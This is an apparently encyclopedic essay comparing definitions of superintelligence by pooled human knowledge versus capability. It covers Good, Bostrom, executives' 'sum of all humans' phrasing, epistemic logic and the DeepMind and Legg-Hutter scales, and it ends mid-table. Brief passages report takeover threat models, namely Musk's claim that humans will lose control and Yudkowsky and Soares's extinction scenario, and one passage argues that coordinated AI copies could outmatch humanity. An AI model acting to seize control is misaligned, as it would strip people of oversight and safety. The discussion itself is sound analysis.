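# Defining superintelligence by aggregated human knowledge or by capability

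## What a definition of superintelligence has to settle

Superintelligence means an intellect, usually hypothetical, that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive domains. It could in principle be biological, but most people who use the word today mean a machine, or artificial superintelligence (often shortened to ASI). Superintelligence is one step above artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI roughly as capable as one human across most cognitive tasks.

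In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) put AGI at the level of the median person. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models are already ahead of people in many respects and fall short mainly in generality. They place a system that matches human experts across a broad set of tasks, but never beats them, between AGI and ASI. No person is an expert at everything, so "human level" does not describe any actual person at that point.

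Most disagreement about superintelligence is about what "exceeds" and "humans" mean. Some definitions require a system to exceed humanity's combined knowledge or intelligence. Others compare what a system can do with what some person or group can do. Writers switch between the two without noticing. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes the literature for confusing AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence, yet the same passage first calls superintelligence superior to "humanity" and a few lines later superior to "the best human brains". These are very different standards, because a system could outdo the best chemist alive without outdoing all chemists together.

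### From Good's machine to Bostrom's two wordings

The usual starting point is a definition by the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

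That argument depends on the word "all" in Good's definition, because only a definition that covers every intellectual activity guarantees that machine design is included. The phrase "any man" supports the argument less well, because it compares the machine with one person at a time, and teams design machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in the late 1990s that designing a new chip took about 400 engineers. A machine that outperformed each of them individually would not necessarily outperform all 400 working together, though many copies of it might.

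Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among the fields, as well as creativity in science. Many people still quote this definition. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they do things that no individual can, he did not count them as intellects, and they perform far worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

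Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* changes his 1998 definition to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats this wording. The new definition drops the list of fields and replaces "smarter", a trait, with "cognitive performance", which an examiner could at least try to score. Most importantly, it replaces "the best human brains" with "humans", which, read literally, could mean a typical person, the best person in each domain, or the species as a whole. In the longer quotation in *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2023), Bostrom still declines to say how anyone would build the intellect or whether it would be conscious, as he had in 1998.

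Bostrom probably had top human performers in mind throughout, despite the change in wording. Wilks (2019) quotes another of his formulas, about outperforming "the best current human minds", and reports that Bostrom conceded it was vague. The survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 asked AI researchers about machines that greatly surpass "every human in most professions", which is stricter than the book about which humans must be surpassed but looser about how many fields this must cover. *Superintelligence*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala last updated in December 2024, still quotes the older wording, "best human brains". However, readers cannot tell from the 2014 sentence alone whether Bostrom meant top performers.

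Bostrom did change his position on groups. In 1998 he ruled out the most obvious human collectives, but by 2014 a collective could qualify in principle if it were good enough. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the third chapter of his 2014 book, lists three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human does but faster, a quality superintelligence does things that humans in practice cannot, and a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact.

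### Knowledge held or tasks done

A usable definition has to specify what to compare, which people to compare against, how large the margin must be, and how to combine scores across people and across domains. Notes from the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, which worked through Bostrom's book, raise several of these points about "human-level" AI, including which abilities the term covers and which humans, or how many, set the level. The notes also show how a careless choice of measure can mislead. If the measure is the share of human jobs that machines have taken over, farm machinery may have reached human level long ago, because almost everyone used to work in farming.

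The most important choice in defining superintelligence is whether to compare knowledge or capability. A complete medical library, for example, holds more surgical knowledge than any surgeon but cannot take out an appendix.

A library cannot diagnose a patient any more than it can operate on one, even though diagnosis requires only thought and no hands. The right pages may be on the shelves, but somebody has to find them among millions, see that two of them bear on the same patient, and draw the conclusion. Giving a first-year student access to the whole library improves the result only somewhat.

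Good estimated that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and that a machine of the early 1960s could already store that many without much difficulty. If the test were holding what one person knows, computers would have passed it about sixty years ago. Good thought the near-magical part of human memory was recall, the ability to bring up the relevant item at the right moment. He treated a large information store as an accessory that would add little to the machine's total cost.

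Chess gives the opposite case. Erler and Müller cite Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi, as examples of what Bostrom calls domain-specific superintelligence. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without a library of human games. It wins without any information about medicine or even the history of chess.

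Good proposed a way to separate stored knowledge from capability in chess. A program might beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which he called a "hollow victory". He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, keeping the bishops on opposite colours and mirroring the arrangement for Black. This would leave the general principles of the game unchanged, but by his count it would give 1,440 distinct starting positions, too many for "parrot learning" of openings to help much. Many later tests of machines on unfamiliar problems follow the same logic.

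Knowledge still matters. A surgeon who had never learned anatomy would be dangerous, and Genewein and colleagues list the capacity to memorise large parts of the internet, which today's systems already have, as one of several advantages of digital intelligence. But they leave it out of their definition of ASI. Bostrom took a similar view of CYC, a very large encyclopedia-like knowledge base with an inference engine attached. A team had been feeding it facts and rules of thumb for over a decade, and he thought it was useful for some practical jobs but hardly a convincing route to superintelligence.

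### Which people, and by how much

The comparison group can be a median person, the best expert, a team, a whole research field or everyone alive. Even the median person is hard to define. Müller and Bostrom's survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a "typical human", and one expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that "most" was also unclear, since it could mean most professions on a list or the professions in which most people work.

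*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) turns this into a general objection. People differ in education, culture and access to tools. There is no standard set of tasks for comparing them, no agreed way to aggregate their abilities, and no fixed budget of resources. The paper concludes that "performs at the level of a human" has no well-defined reference point, however good the engineering becomes.

The objection seems right about single-sentence definitions, but how much it matters depends on the definition's purpose. Genewein and colleagues think of intelligence as a continuum and want to discuss routes from AGI to ASI, so they only need AGI and ASI to be far apart on it. A forecaster or legislator who needs a yes-or-no answer requires a more precise definition.

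A system would also surpass the larger groups at different times, and using one word for both stages hides the time between them. A review of Bostrom's book on the website Fourmilab predicts machines more intelligent than "any human being who has ever lived", and only later, through self-improvement, machines superior to human society as a whole.

Neither Good nor Bostrom gave a number for the margin. Good wrote "far", and Bostrom wrote "much" and then "greatly". Good's one attempt at a figure was about money. Another author had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times that, or a "megakeynes".

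*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which grades AI systems in numbered levels, does supply a formula. For each family of tasks, take the system's average quality $q_A$ and that of a group of human experts $q_H$, and divide the lead by its standard error:

$$m = \frac{q_A - q_H}{\sigma_\Delta}, \qquad \sigma_\Delta = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the task-by-task lead}}{\sqrt{\text{number of tasks}}}$$

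The system passes a family if $m$ reaches a set threshold, for instance 2. To qualify for the top level, superintelligence, it must pass every family tested and meet further conditions, such as sustained self-improvement.

Measuring the lead in standard errors is more precise than "greatly", but it shows how confident we can be that the system is ahead, rather than how far ahead it is. Suppose the system leads the experts by one point on average, and the lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of ten points. On 100 tasks the standard error is 1 and $m$ is 1, so the system fails. On 400 tasks the standard error is 0.5 and $m$ is 2, so the same system passes. A definition meant to capture "far exceeds" would also need a minimum size for the lead.

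### Adding up people and domains

The rule for combining scores gets the least attention, yet it can change whether a machine counts as superintelligent. Suppose a chemist scores 90 out of 100 on a chemistry test and 40 on a law test, a lawyer scores 30 and 85, and a machine scores 88 on both. The machine passes if it must beat the average of the best human scores, which is 87.5, but fails if it must beat the best human score in each subject, because the chemist scored 90 in chemistry.

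The machine easily wins on average marks, with 88 against 65 and 57.5. If it has to beat the best person in each subject, it fails, because the chemist scores two points higher in chemistry. Good's definition requires the second kind of win. The machine has to beat the top performer in every activity, although no single person is the best at all of them. If the machine has to beat the two people's marks added together, its target in chemistry is 120 on a test with a maximum of 100, which doesn't describe anyone's knowledge of chemistry.

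Another weakness of averages is that strength in one domain can make up for failure in another. Genewein and colleagues take inspiration from the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence as average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. They acknowledge that real systems may be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A rule that requires success in "practically every field" hides much less of this unevenness, if any, than an average can.

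Cooperation also complicates the human side of the comparison. *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of societies of AI agents, uses a minimal definition of collective intelligence that applies equally well to people. Under this definition, a group is collectively intelligent when its result is better than its best member's result alone. Adding members doesn't guarantee this, since a thousand people who never read one another's work are still working as individuals. But a chemist and a lawyer who talk to each other may win a patent case that neither could have handled alone. The human standard a superintelligence must exceed is then higher than their individual scores would show.

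How much a group's intelligence rises as people are added depends on the task, so no general rule converts a number of people into a level of intelligence. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet quickly. One person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would be only a bit quicker than one.

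### Five definitions side by side

The table compares four definitions from the literature with the popular phrase "smarter than all humans combined". Elon Musk and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt have used versions of this phrase.

| Definition | What it compares | Comparison group | Margin | How scores combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Intellectual activities | Any one person, however clever | "Far surpass" | Every activity must pass |
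| Bostrom, 1998 | Smartness, field by field | The best human brains | "Much smarter" | Practically every field must pass |
| Bostrom, 2014, as quoted by Müller and Bostrom | Cognitive performance | "Humans", otherwise open | "Greatly exceeds" | Virtually all domains must pass; no rule for people |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale*, 2025 | Measured quality on tasks | Groups of experts | A set number of standard errors | Averages within a family of tasks; every family must pass |
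| "Smarter than all humans combined" | Knowledge or intelligence | Everyone | Any lead | Pooling or addition, depending on the reading |

The first four are capability definitions, which set the threshold by what a system can do, regardless of what it knows. Bostrom's "smarter" is the least explicit about this, but he excluded the scientific community on the grounds that it performs poorly in many fields. The popular phrase is an aggregation definition, which sets the threshold at either humanity's pooled knowledge or its summed intelligence, two different ideas.

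On the stock reading, a superintelligence holds everything that humans know. Pooling knowledge has a fairly clear meaning, at least for plain facts, because duplicates are counted only once. If a billion people know that ice floats, they contribute one item. On the sum reading, a superintelligence exceeds the total intelligence of all humans. Duplicates would presumably each count, since a billion minds are supposed to add up to more than one, but nobody has supplied a unit of intelligence for adding them.

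A capability definition can also compare a system with all of humanity without adding up human intelligence, because it compares results. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes superintelligence as able to perform intellectual feats that no human "or even collection of humans" can. Genewein and colleagues set their bar at large groups of human experts. Such a definition must also require breadth if it is to exclude chess engines, which probably already play better than any collection of humans could.

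## Definitions based on pooled human knowledge or intelligence

Definitions that compare superintelligence with all of humanity combined come mostly from technology executives' public statements, and their wording changes between occasions. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt wrote on LinkedIn that superintelligence is "intelligence beyond the sum of all humans". Smith (2025), in *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech’s holy grail*, quotes the post directly after Bostrom's 2014 definition and doesn't mention that the two set different standards.

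Schmidt has used other standards too. Iyer (2025), in *US Lawmakers Probe AI's Role in Energy and Climate*, transcribes his testimony to Congress from three months earlier, in which he defined superintelligence as intelligence higher than that of humans, without referring to their sum. In Moonshots (2025), an episode of Peter Diamandis's podcast, he defined it as intelligence "equal to the sum of everyone" and immediately added "or even better than all humans". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, speaking alongside him, said she agreed, but then gave the everyday definition as AI that is "better than any human", which compares AI with individuals and so doesn't quite match Schmidt's definition.

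By March 2026, in Moonshots (2026), Schmidt was describing superintelligence in terms of the number of researchers rather than the knowledge of humanity as a whole. He said people in San Francisco expect a "superintelligence moment" when a company with a thousand AI researchers switches on perhaps a million AI agents that also do research, limited only by the supply of electricity.

Elon Musk has been more consistent. In March 2024 he replied on X to a clip of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'* reproduces the post, in which Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than "any single human" and, some years after that, "smarter than all humans combined". Popular statements don't usually separate these two thresholds. A month later Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans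 by next year*, reported a similar pair of predictions but paraphrased the second as smarter than "every human on earth". If that phrase means each person individually, the second prediction is the same as the first.

Musk returned to the idea in July 2026. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he said that AI may soon exceed "the sum of human intelligence", and so could do everything better than humans, except perhaps be human. The magazine's own article about the interview, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, also uses the word "sum". But Musk's conclusion doesn't follow. A machine could have more intelligence in total while people remained better at particular tasks, just as a country can have the world's largest economy and still grow no coffee.

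In the clip, Kurzweil sets a lower threshold than Musk does in his reply. Business Today's *Elon Musk says AI will become smarter than humans by 2029* (2024) quotes Kurzweil as saying that AI would "match any person", which compares AI with individuals rather than with pooled human intelligence. His earlier book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) does use an aggregate, forecasting machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence of the time.

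Schmidt, Musk and Kurzweil all refer to intelligence, so the aggregate they describe is best read as the sum of human intelligence. None of them explicitly defines a superintelligence as a system that holds everything humans know. Some scholar may have defended a definition based purely on knowledge, but the definitions by Good, Bostrom, and Genewein and colleagues are all about capability.

Defining superintelligence by how much a system knows is still worth considering, because people use breadth of knowledge as evidence that AI is already superhuman. Li did so on Moonshots, pointing out that AI knows things "from chemistry to biology to sports" and translates between dozens of languages. She also doubted that AI could be a Newton, saying that a system given all our data on the movements of the stars and planets would not deduce his laws of motion.

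Schmidt answered with a similar test, in which a computer is given everything that people knew in 1902 and must come up with relativity, which Einstein began publishing in 1905. He thought that the systems of late 2025 would fail. A computer that failed would still meet the stock reading for 1902, because it would hold all the knowledge of that year. Schmidt evidently wants more than that, since in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025) he told Congress that a key marker even of AGI would be producing knowledge from its own findings, beyond retrieving and recombining what humans have written.

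### What everyone knows between them

The simplest way to pool knowledge is to put everybody's facts on one list and cross out the duplicates. If $F_i$ is the set of facts that person $i$ knows, the list is the union of all these sets:

$$U = F_1 \cup F_2 \cup \dots \cup F_n$$

A machine meets the stock reading if it knows every item in $U$.

The length of this list depends almost entirely on how much people's knowledge overlaps. Good's ceiling of ten million statements per lifetime gives a rough range. The list would have ten million entries if all eight billion people knew the same ten million things, and could have 80 quadrillion ($8 \times 10^{16}$) if no two people shared a fact. The real figure is somewhere in between and would be very hard to measure.

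If superintelligence means knowing everything that humans collectively know, most of the required facts would be useless, such as where each person left their keys or what they had for breakfast. An AI system that cured every cancer would not qualify if it lacked these facts. The definition therefore has to be restricted, perhaps to facts that experts in some field consider worth teaching. A good research library would then come close to qualifying, although it cannot diagnose a patient.

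The union also leaves out conclusions that need facts from more than one person. Suppose a nurse knows that a patient takes a certain drug, and a pharmacist who has never met the patient knows that grapefruit juice is dangerous for anyone taking that drug. If nobody knows that grapefruit juice is dangerous for this patient, the union doesn't include that fact, even though it follows directly from two facts that the union does include.

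Logicians call this kind of conclusion distributed knowledge. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, gives the standard account, which uses epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge. In this account, a "world" is one complete way that things might be, and a person knows a statement if it is true in every world they cannot rule out.

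Call "the patient takes the drug" $p$, and "grapefruit juice is dangerous for the patient" $q$. The nurse knows $p$, and the pharmacist knows "if $p$ then $q$". There are four possible worlds:

| World | Nurse | Pharmacist | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ true, $q$ true | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| $p$ true, $q$ false | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| $p$ false, $q$ true | Impossible | Possible | Impossible |
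| $p$ false, $q$ false | Impossible | Possible | Impossible |

Neither the nurse nor the pharmacist knows $q$. The nurse cannot rule out the second world, in which the juice is harmless, and the pharmacist cannot rule out the fourth, in which the patient doesn't take the drug. Only the first world is possible for both of them, and $q$ is true there, so $q$ is distributed knowledge between them.

The general rule works the same way for a group $G$ of any size. Let $R_i$ link each world to the worlds that person $i$ cannot rule out when in it. Then, in a model $M$ whose actual world is $s$:

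$$(M,s) \models D_G\,\varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad (M,t) \models \varphi \ \text{ for every } t \text{ such that } (s,t) \in \bigcap_{i \in G} R_i$$

The group has distributed knowledge of a statement $\varphi$ when $\varphi$ is true in every world that no member can rule out. Fagin and his co-authors compare this to what a wise man would know if he had complete knowledge of what each member knows.

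A stock reading based on distributed knowledge is far more demanding than one based on the union, because a machine would have to know everything that follows from all human knowledge put together. This sounds much closer to what people mean by superintelligence, since such a machine would have drawn every connection we have missed.

This definition is too demanding because its logic assumes that anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them, however long the proof. Anyone who knows the rules of chess would therefore know whether White can force a win, since the rules determine the answer. In fact nobody knows, and checking every line of play is far beyond any computer. Humanity would also count as already knowing some mathematical theorems whose proofs are too long for any physical machine to write down.

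The stock reading therefore ranges from a standard that a library nearly meets to one that nothing can meet. A sensible definition would fall in between and include the conclusions that someone could reach with a reasonable amount of work. Fagin and his co-authors discuss several ways to weaken the assumption of perfect deduction, such as counting only what an agent can work out with the procedure it has. Two systems that hold the same facts could then differ enormously in what they know because one reasons better, so the definition would be at least partly about capability.

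Contradictions cause a separate problem. Knowledge in this logic is always true, so two people cannot know contradictory things. But the books and web pages that AI systems learn from contain many false claims. Suppose the nurse believes that the patient takes the drug and the pharmacist believes that he doesn't. No world fits both beliefs. If we apply the rule for distributed knowledge to these beliefs, every statement follows, because there is no world left in which it could be false. Pooling what people say therefore requires some way of deciding whom to trust, which collecting more claims does not provide.

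### Know-how and local knowledge

A list of statements also omits tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have not written down and often cannot. Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know more than we can tell. For example, people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but usually can't explain how they do it.

Writing down a skill may not help much. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi explained that cyclists stay upright by steering into the fall, along a curve whose sharpness, for a given tilt, is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and memorizing it would not teach someone to ride.

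If a definition based on the stock of human knowledge leaves out tacit knowledge, it ignores much of what surgeons, cooks and experimental scientists know. If it includes tacit knowledge, an examiner has to find out whether a machine has it, and the only obvious way is to have the machine perform a task that requires it, such as riding a bicycle.

Polanyi's argument was a serious obstacle for programs like CYC, which people had to fill with explicit facts and rules, but it is less of one for systems that learn from examples. Nobody ever managed to write down how people recognize faces, yet machines now do it very well because engineers could train them on huge numbers of photographs. Machines can therefore learn tacit knowledge if there are plenty of recordings to learn it from.

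Recordings capture less of manual skills. A video of an operation, for example, doesn't show how hard the surgeon pressed. On Moonshots, Li expected robots with human dexterity to take much longer than enthusiasts assumed. Even Musk told The Economist that digital intelligence still lacks "end effectors", parts such as hands that act on the physical world, though he expects humanoid robots to supply them.

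Other knowledge is easy to state but scattered. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek opposed central planning, arguing that no planner could ever collect the facts an economy depends on. Many of these facts concern a particular time and place. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo vessels would otherwise sail half empty. Thousands of people hold such facts, some of which contradict one another, and many are out of date before they could reach a planner.

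Hayek also argued that people can use this knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without knowing why. What humanity can do with its scattered knowledge therefore doesn't depend on any single person holding it all. This is a difficulty for the stock reading, which requires one system to hold everything.

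The usual reply is that an AI system could collect local knowledge after its makers release it. Many shippers would tell an assistant with hundreds of millions of users about their half-empty vessels, sensors could send it data on mines and roads all day, and the system could run experiments to find out what nobody knows yet. Schmidt told Congress that mathematics and programming are largely self-contained, so a system can generate and check its own training data in those fields using little besides electricity. In biology, somebody has to run experiments in the real world.

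This reply seems right about what is possible. Hayek was writing about officials with paper forms, and a machine that talks to millions of people every day is in a much better position to gather local knowledge. But it would still have to overcome people's reasons for keeping quiet. The shipper who tells everyone about half-empty vessels loses his income. Some local facts also don't exist until people act. A bidder at an auction may discover how much she is willing to pay only when somebody outbids her. An AI system could learn her limit by holding the auction, but it would then be relying on a market, much as Hayek recommended.

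How quickly a system can learn a local fact when it needs one also matters more than how many it already knows. A system that had no stored facts about shipping but could find the right vessel in a minute would be more useful than one with a complete list of vessels from last month.

### Why intelligence does not add up

The sum reading avoids these problems about facts because it adds up intelligence instead, but it still needs a unit. In *Elon Musk Believes AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence In Five Years*, the workplace analyst Josh Bersin objects to Musk's forecast, arguing that intelligence is much more than recalling and using facts. He divides intelligence into horsepower, information, judgement and wisdom, and thinks AI may lack quite a bit of it. His division is informal, but any division into parts makes a total hard to define, because someone has to decide, for example, how much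 horsepower makes up for a lack of wisdom.

Fair Observer's *Devil's Dictionary*, a satirical column, makes a related point about another of Schmidt's phrases, computers "smarter than the sum of humans". In a mock definition, the column accuses Silicon Valley of dropping consciousness, conscientiousness and conscience from the meaning of intelligence. The joke works because Schmidt's phrase doesn't specify whether the sum includes these qualities.

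IQ can't serve as a unit for adding up intelligence, because a score only shows how a person ranks against others. Psychologists set the average at 100 and spread the scores so that about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. A score of 130 means that someone did better than roughly 98 percent of people their age. It doesn't mean that they have 30 percent more intelligence than the average person, and combining two people with scores of 100 doesn't give the intelligence of one person with a score of 200.

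Adding up the IQ scores of eight billion people would give about 800 billion points, but that total has no meaning. On the usual bell curve, the highest-ranking person among eight billion would score only about 195. A machine that beat everyone would rank first whether it was slightly better or a million times better, and the ranking couldn't show the difference. On Moonshots, Diamandis credited OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro with an IQ of about 148 and said that there was no ceiling, although he admitted that the number loses its meaning at some point. Around one person in 1,500 reaches that score, or over five million people alive today. Even taken at face value, it doesn't show how the model compares with everybody combined.

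A more general reason that ranks cannot be added is that the result depends on which numbers represent them. Suppose three people score 1, 2 and 3 on a test and a machine scores 5. The people's total is 6, so the machine falls short of the sum. Squaring every score leaves everyone in the same order, but the people now total 14 and the machine has 25, so it exceeds the sum although nobody's performance has changed. If the scores show only who did better than whom, there is no reason to prefer one set of numbers to the other, and so no answer to whether the machine exceeds the sum.

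Kurzweil came closer to a workable unit by measuring computation. In *The Singularity Is Near* he estimated that reproducing what one human brain does would take about $10^{16}$ calculations per second, or $10^{26}$ for ten billion people. Calculations per second have a true zero and can be added, so "more than all human brains combined" has a definite meaning, but that meaning is only more computing hardware. The measure ignores what people have learned, so a world of eight billion people who had never learned to read would count as exactly as intelligent as ours.

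Another option is to add up work, which people at least already measure and pay for. Schmidt's million research agents suggest a unit such as the research that one good researcher does in a day. Overlap is a problem here too, because a million agents running on the same model may have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. If they do, their combined output could be worth much less than a million times the output of one.

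Human effort also overlaps, and some of it cancels out. Two brilliant lawyers on opposite sides of a case use much of their intelligence to counter each other. A simple sum counts both in full, although the result may be no more useful than if both sides had hired mediocre lawyers. Summing everyone's intelligence could therefore greatly overstate what humanity manages to do with it.

### The case for comparing AI with everyone

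Despite these problems, aggregation definitions account for what people can do together, which comparisons with individuals miss. No single person could build a power station or produce a vaccine from scratch. A machine slightly smarter than the smartest person alive would still exist alongside billions of people who have laboratories, armies and governments. Whether AI could outmatch human civilization therefore depends on how it compares with humanity's combined abilities.

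Musk and Schmidt both use the word "superintelligence" when talking about power on this scale. In the interview with The Economist, Musk also said that humans are unlikely to remain in control, just as nobody would expect chimpanzees to be in charge of us. The chimpanzee comparison supports an aggregation definition better than an individual one. A lone human without tools is not obviously more powerful than a chimpanzee. Humans dominate chimpanzees because they pool what they know and pass it on, so each generation builds on earlier discoveries. According to Iyer's transcript of his testimony, Schmidt warned that if China reached superintelligence first, it would change the global balance of power in ways that nobody could predict.

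The other argument is that a system that knows every field well, as no person does, may notice things that no specialist would, even if it is no better than the specialists within their own fields. On Moonshots, Schmidt described highly creative people as experts in one area who sense that a mechanism from it would solve a problem in another. In the 1980s, the information scientist Don Swanson showed that combining bodies of research whose authors did not read each other could produce useful medical hypotheses. A definition that mentions pooled knowledge at least draws attention to this advantage.

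Breadth is a good reason to include many fields in a definition, but it doesn't require adding up people's intelligence. The argument about power is a better reason to use a sum, but it is weakened by the fact that humanity doesn't act as a single agent. People compete, keep secrets from one another and disagree about what they want, and small, well-organized groups have often ruled much larger populations. An AI system whose copies worked together closely might therefore outmatch humanity in practice while still well below the sum of human intelligence, however that was measured. A threshold set at the sum would then come too late to serve as a warning.

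## Definitions that compare AI with individual people

Comparing an AI system with one person at a time avoids the problem of adding up human intelligence, because an examiner only has to find out which does better at each task. Someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how many the system may do worse on.

### Scales that end above every human

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, rates AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it does that well. Each performance level has a narrow form, covering one task or a few, and a general form, covering a wide range of non-physical tasks.

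| Level | Performance | Narrow systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculators |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
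| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero |

A general system at level 5 is an artificial superintelligence. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT a level 1 general system, because it was competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays, and weaker at most others.

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so the middle levels are harder to reach than they sound. A system at the 50th percentile of tax lawyers gives far better tax advice than the median person. At the top level, counting only skilled adults makes no difference, since a system that beats every tax lawyer presumably beats everyone else too.

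The 100% refers to people rather than tasks. Morris and colleagues set each level by a system's minimum performance over most tasks, so a level 5 system could still do worse than people at some of them. They also don't require a margin, so a system that only slightly outperformed the best human on most tasks would be an ASI on this scale, although Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" would exclude it.

It is also hard to establish that a system beats everyone. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) consider requiring a system to match the highest score in a human sample, but point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of people tested. On the usual bell curve for IQ, the best of 100 people would typically score about 138, and the best of a million about 173.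 A system that narrowly beat everyone in a sample of 100 might lose to tens of millions of people outside it.

Any system that can do a task nobody can do meets Level 5's standard of outperforming all humans at that task. Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might communicate with animals or decode thoughts from brain signals. By the same standard, a metal detector is superhuman at finding buried coins. Such abilities add to what a system can do, but on their own they are poor evidence of intelligence.

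The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a stricter scale in *Superintelligent*, a 2016 encyclopedia entry first published on the website Arbital. The scale grades performance in one domain at a time. Subhuman performance is worse than that of most humans, and par-human performance is about as good as theirs. A weakly superhuman system beats everyone most of the time and most people all of the time. A strongly superhuman system beats everyone by a significant margin, and optimal performance cannot be improved.

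A superintelligence, on this scale, must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. Yudkowsky needs the word "optimal" because of games like tic-tac-toe, in which a careful person can force a draw against a perfect player. Good's machine, which must "far surpass" people in all intellectual activities, could not exist if tic-tac-toe is one of them. The word "optimal" also covers other tasks in which people can match the best possible performance, such as adding two-digit numbers.

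Yudkowsky also describes a property that could test for superintelligence without a list of tasks. No person or group should be able to predict the direction of a superintelligence's mistakes, or find a plan that serves its goals better than its own. It might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but nobody should be able to tell that its estimate is probably 10 percent too low. One clear counterexample would be strong evidence that a system is not superintelligent, but failing to find one would prove little unless capable people had searched hard.

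In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish two terms that many writers treat as one. They use "superhuman" for AI that is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals, even if only mildly, though top humans may still win at a few tasks. They use "superintelligent" for AI that vastly outstrips people, and with which neither individuals nor real-world groups can compete in any practically important domain.

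The book mostly uses the two words interchangeably. The difference matters in its takeover scenario, where the AIs start out only slightly smarter than people. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI could cause human extinction without being superintelligent in their full sense. If they are right, a safety rule that applies only to superintelligence would take effect too late.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

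Morris and colleagues deliberately didn't propose a list of tasks, and without one, nobody can use their scale to rate a system definitively. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) avoids the problem by including every task a computer program could describe. Legg and Hutter also left people out of the definition, because they thought rankings like IQ would work badly for machines, some of which might outperform others by many orders of magnitude.

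In their setup, an agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. Chess is one environment, with a reward for winning. The agent's intelligence is its expected reward across all environments, with a weight for each:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$.
- $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
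- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine".

Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight. Legg and Hutter base this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

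Suppose there were only three environments. In the first, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the agent gets a reward for alternating between the buttons. The third is chess. The complexities in the table are invented and much too small, but they show how the sum works.

| Environment | $K$ | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
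| Alternating pays | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 12 | 1/4,096 | 1 | 0 |

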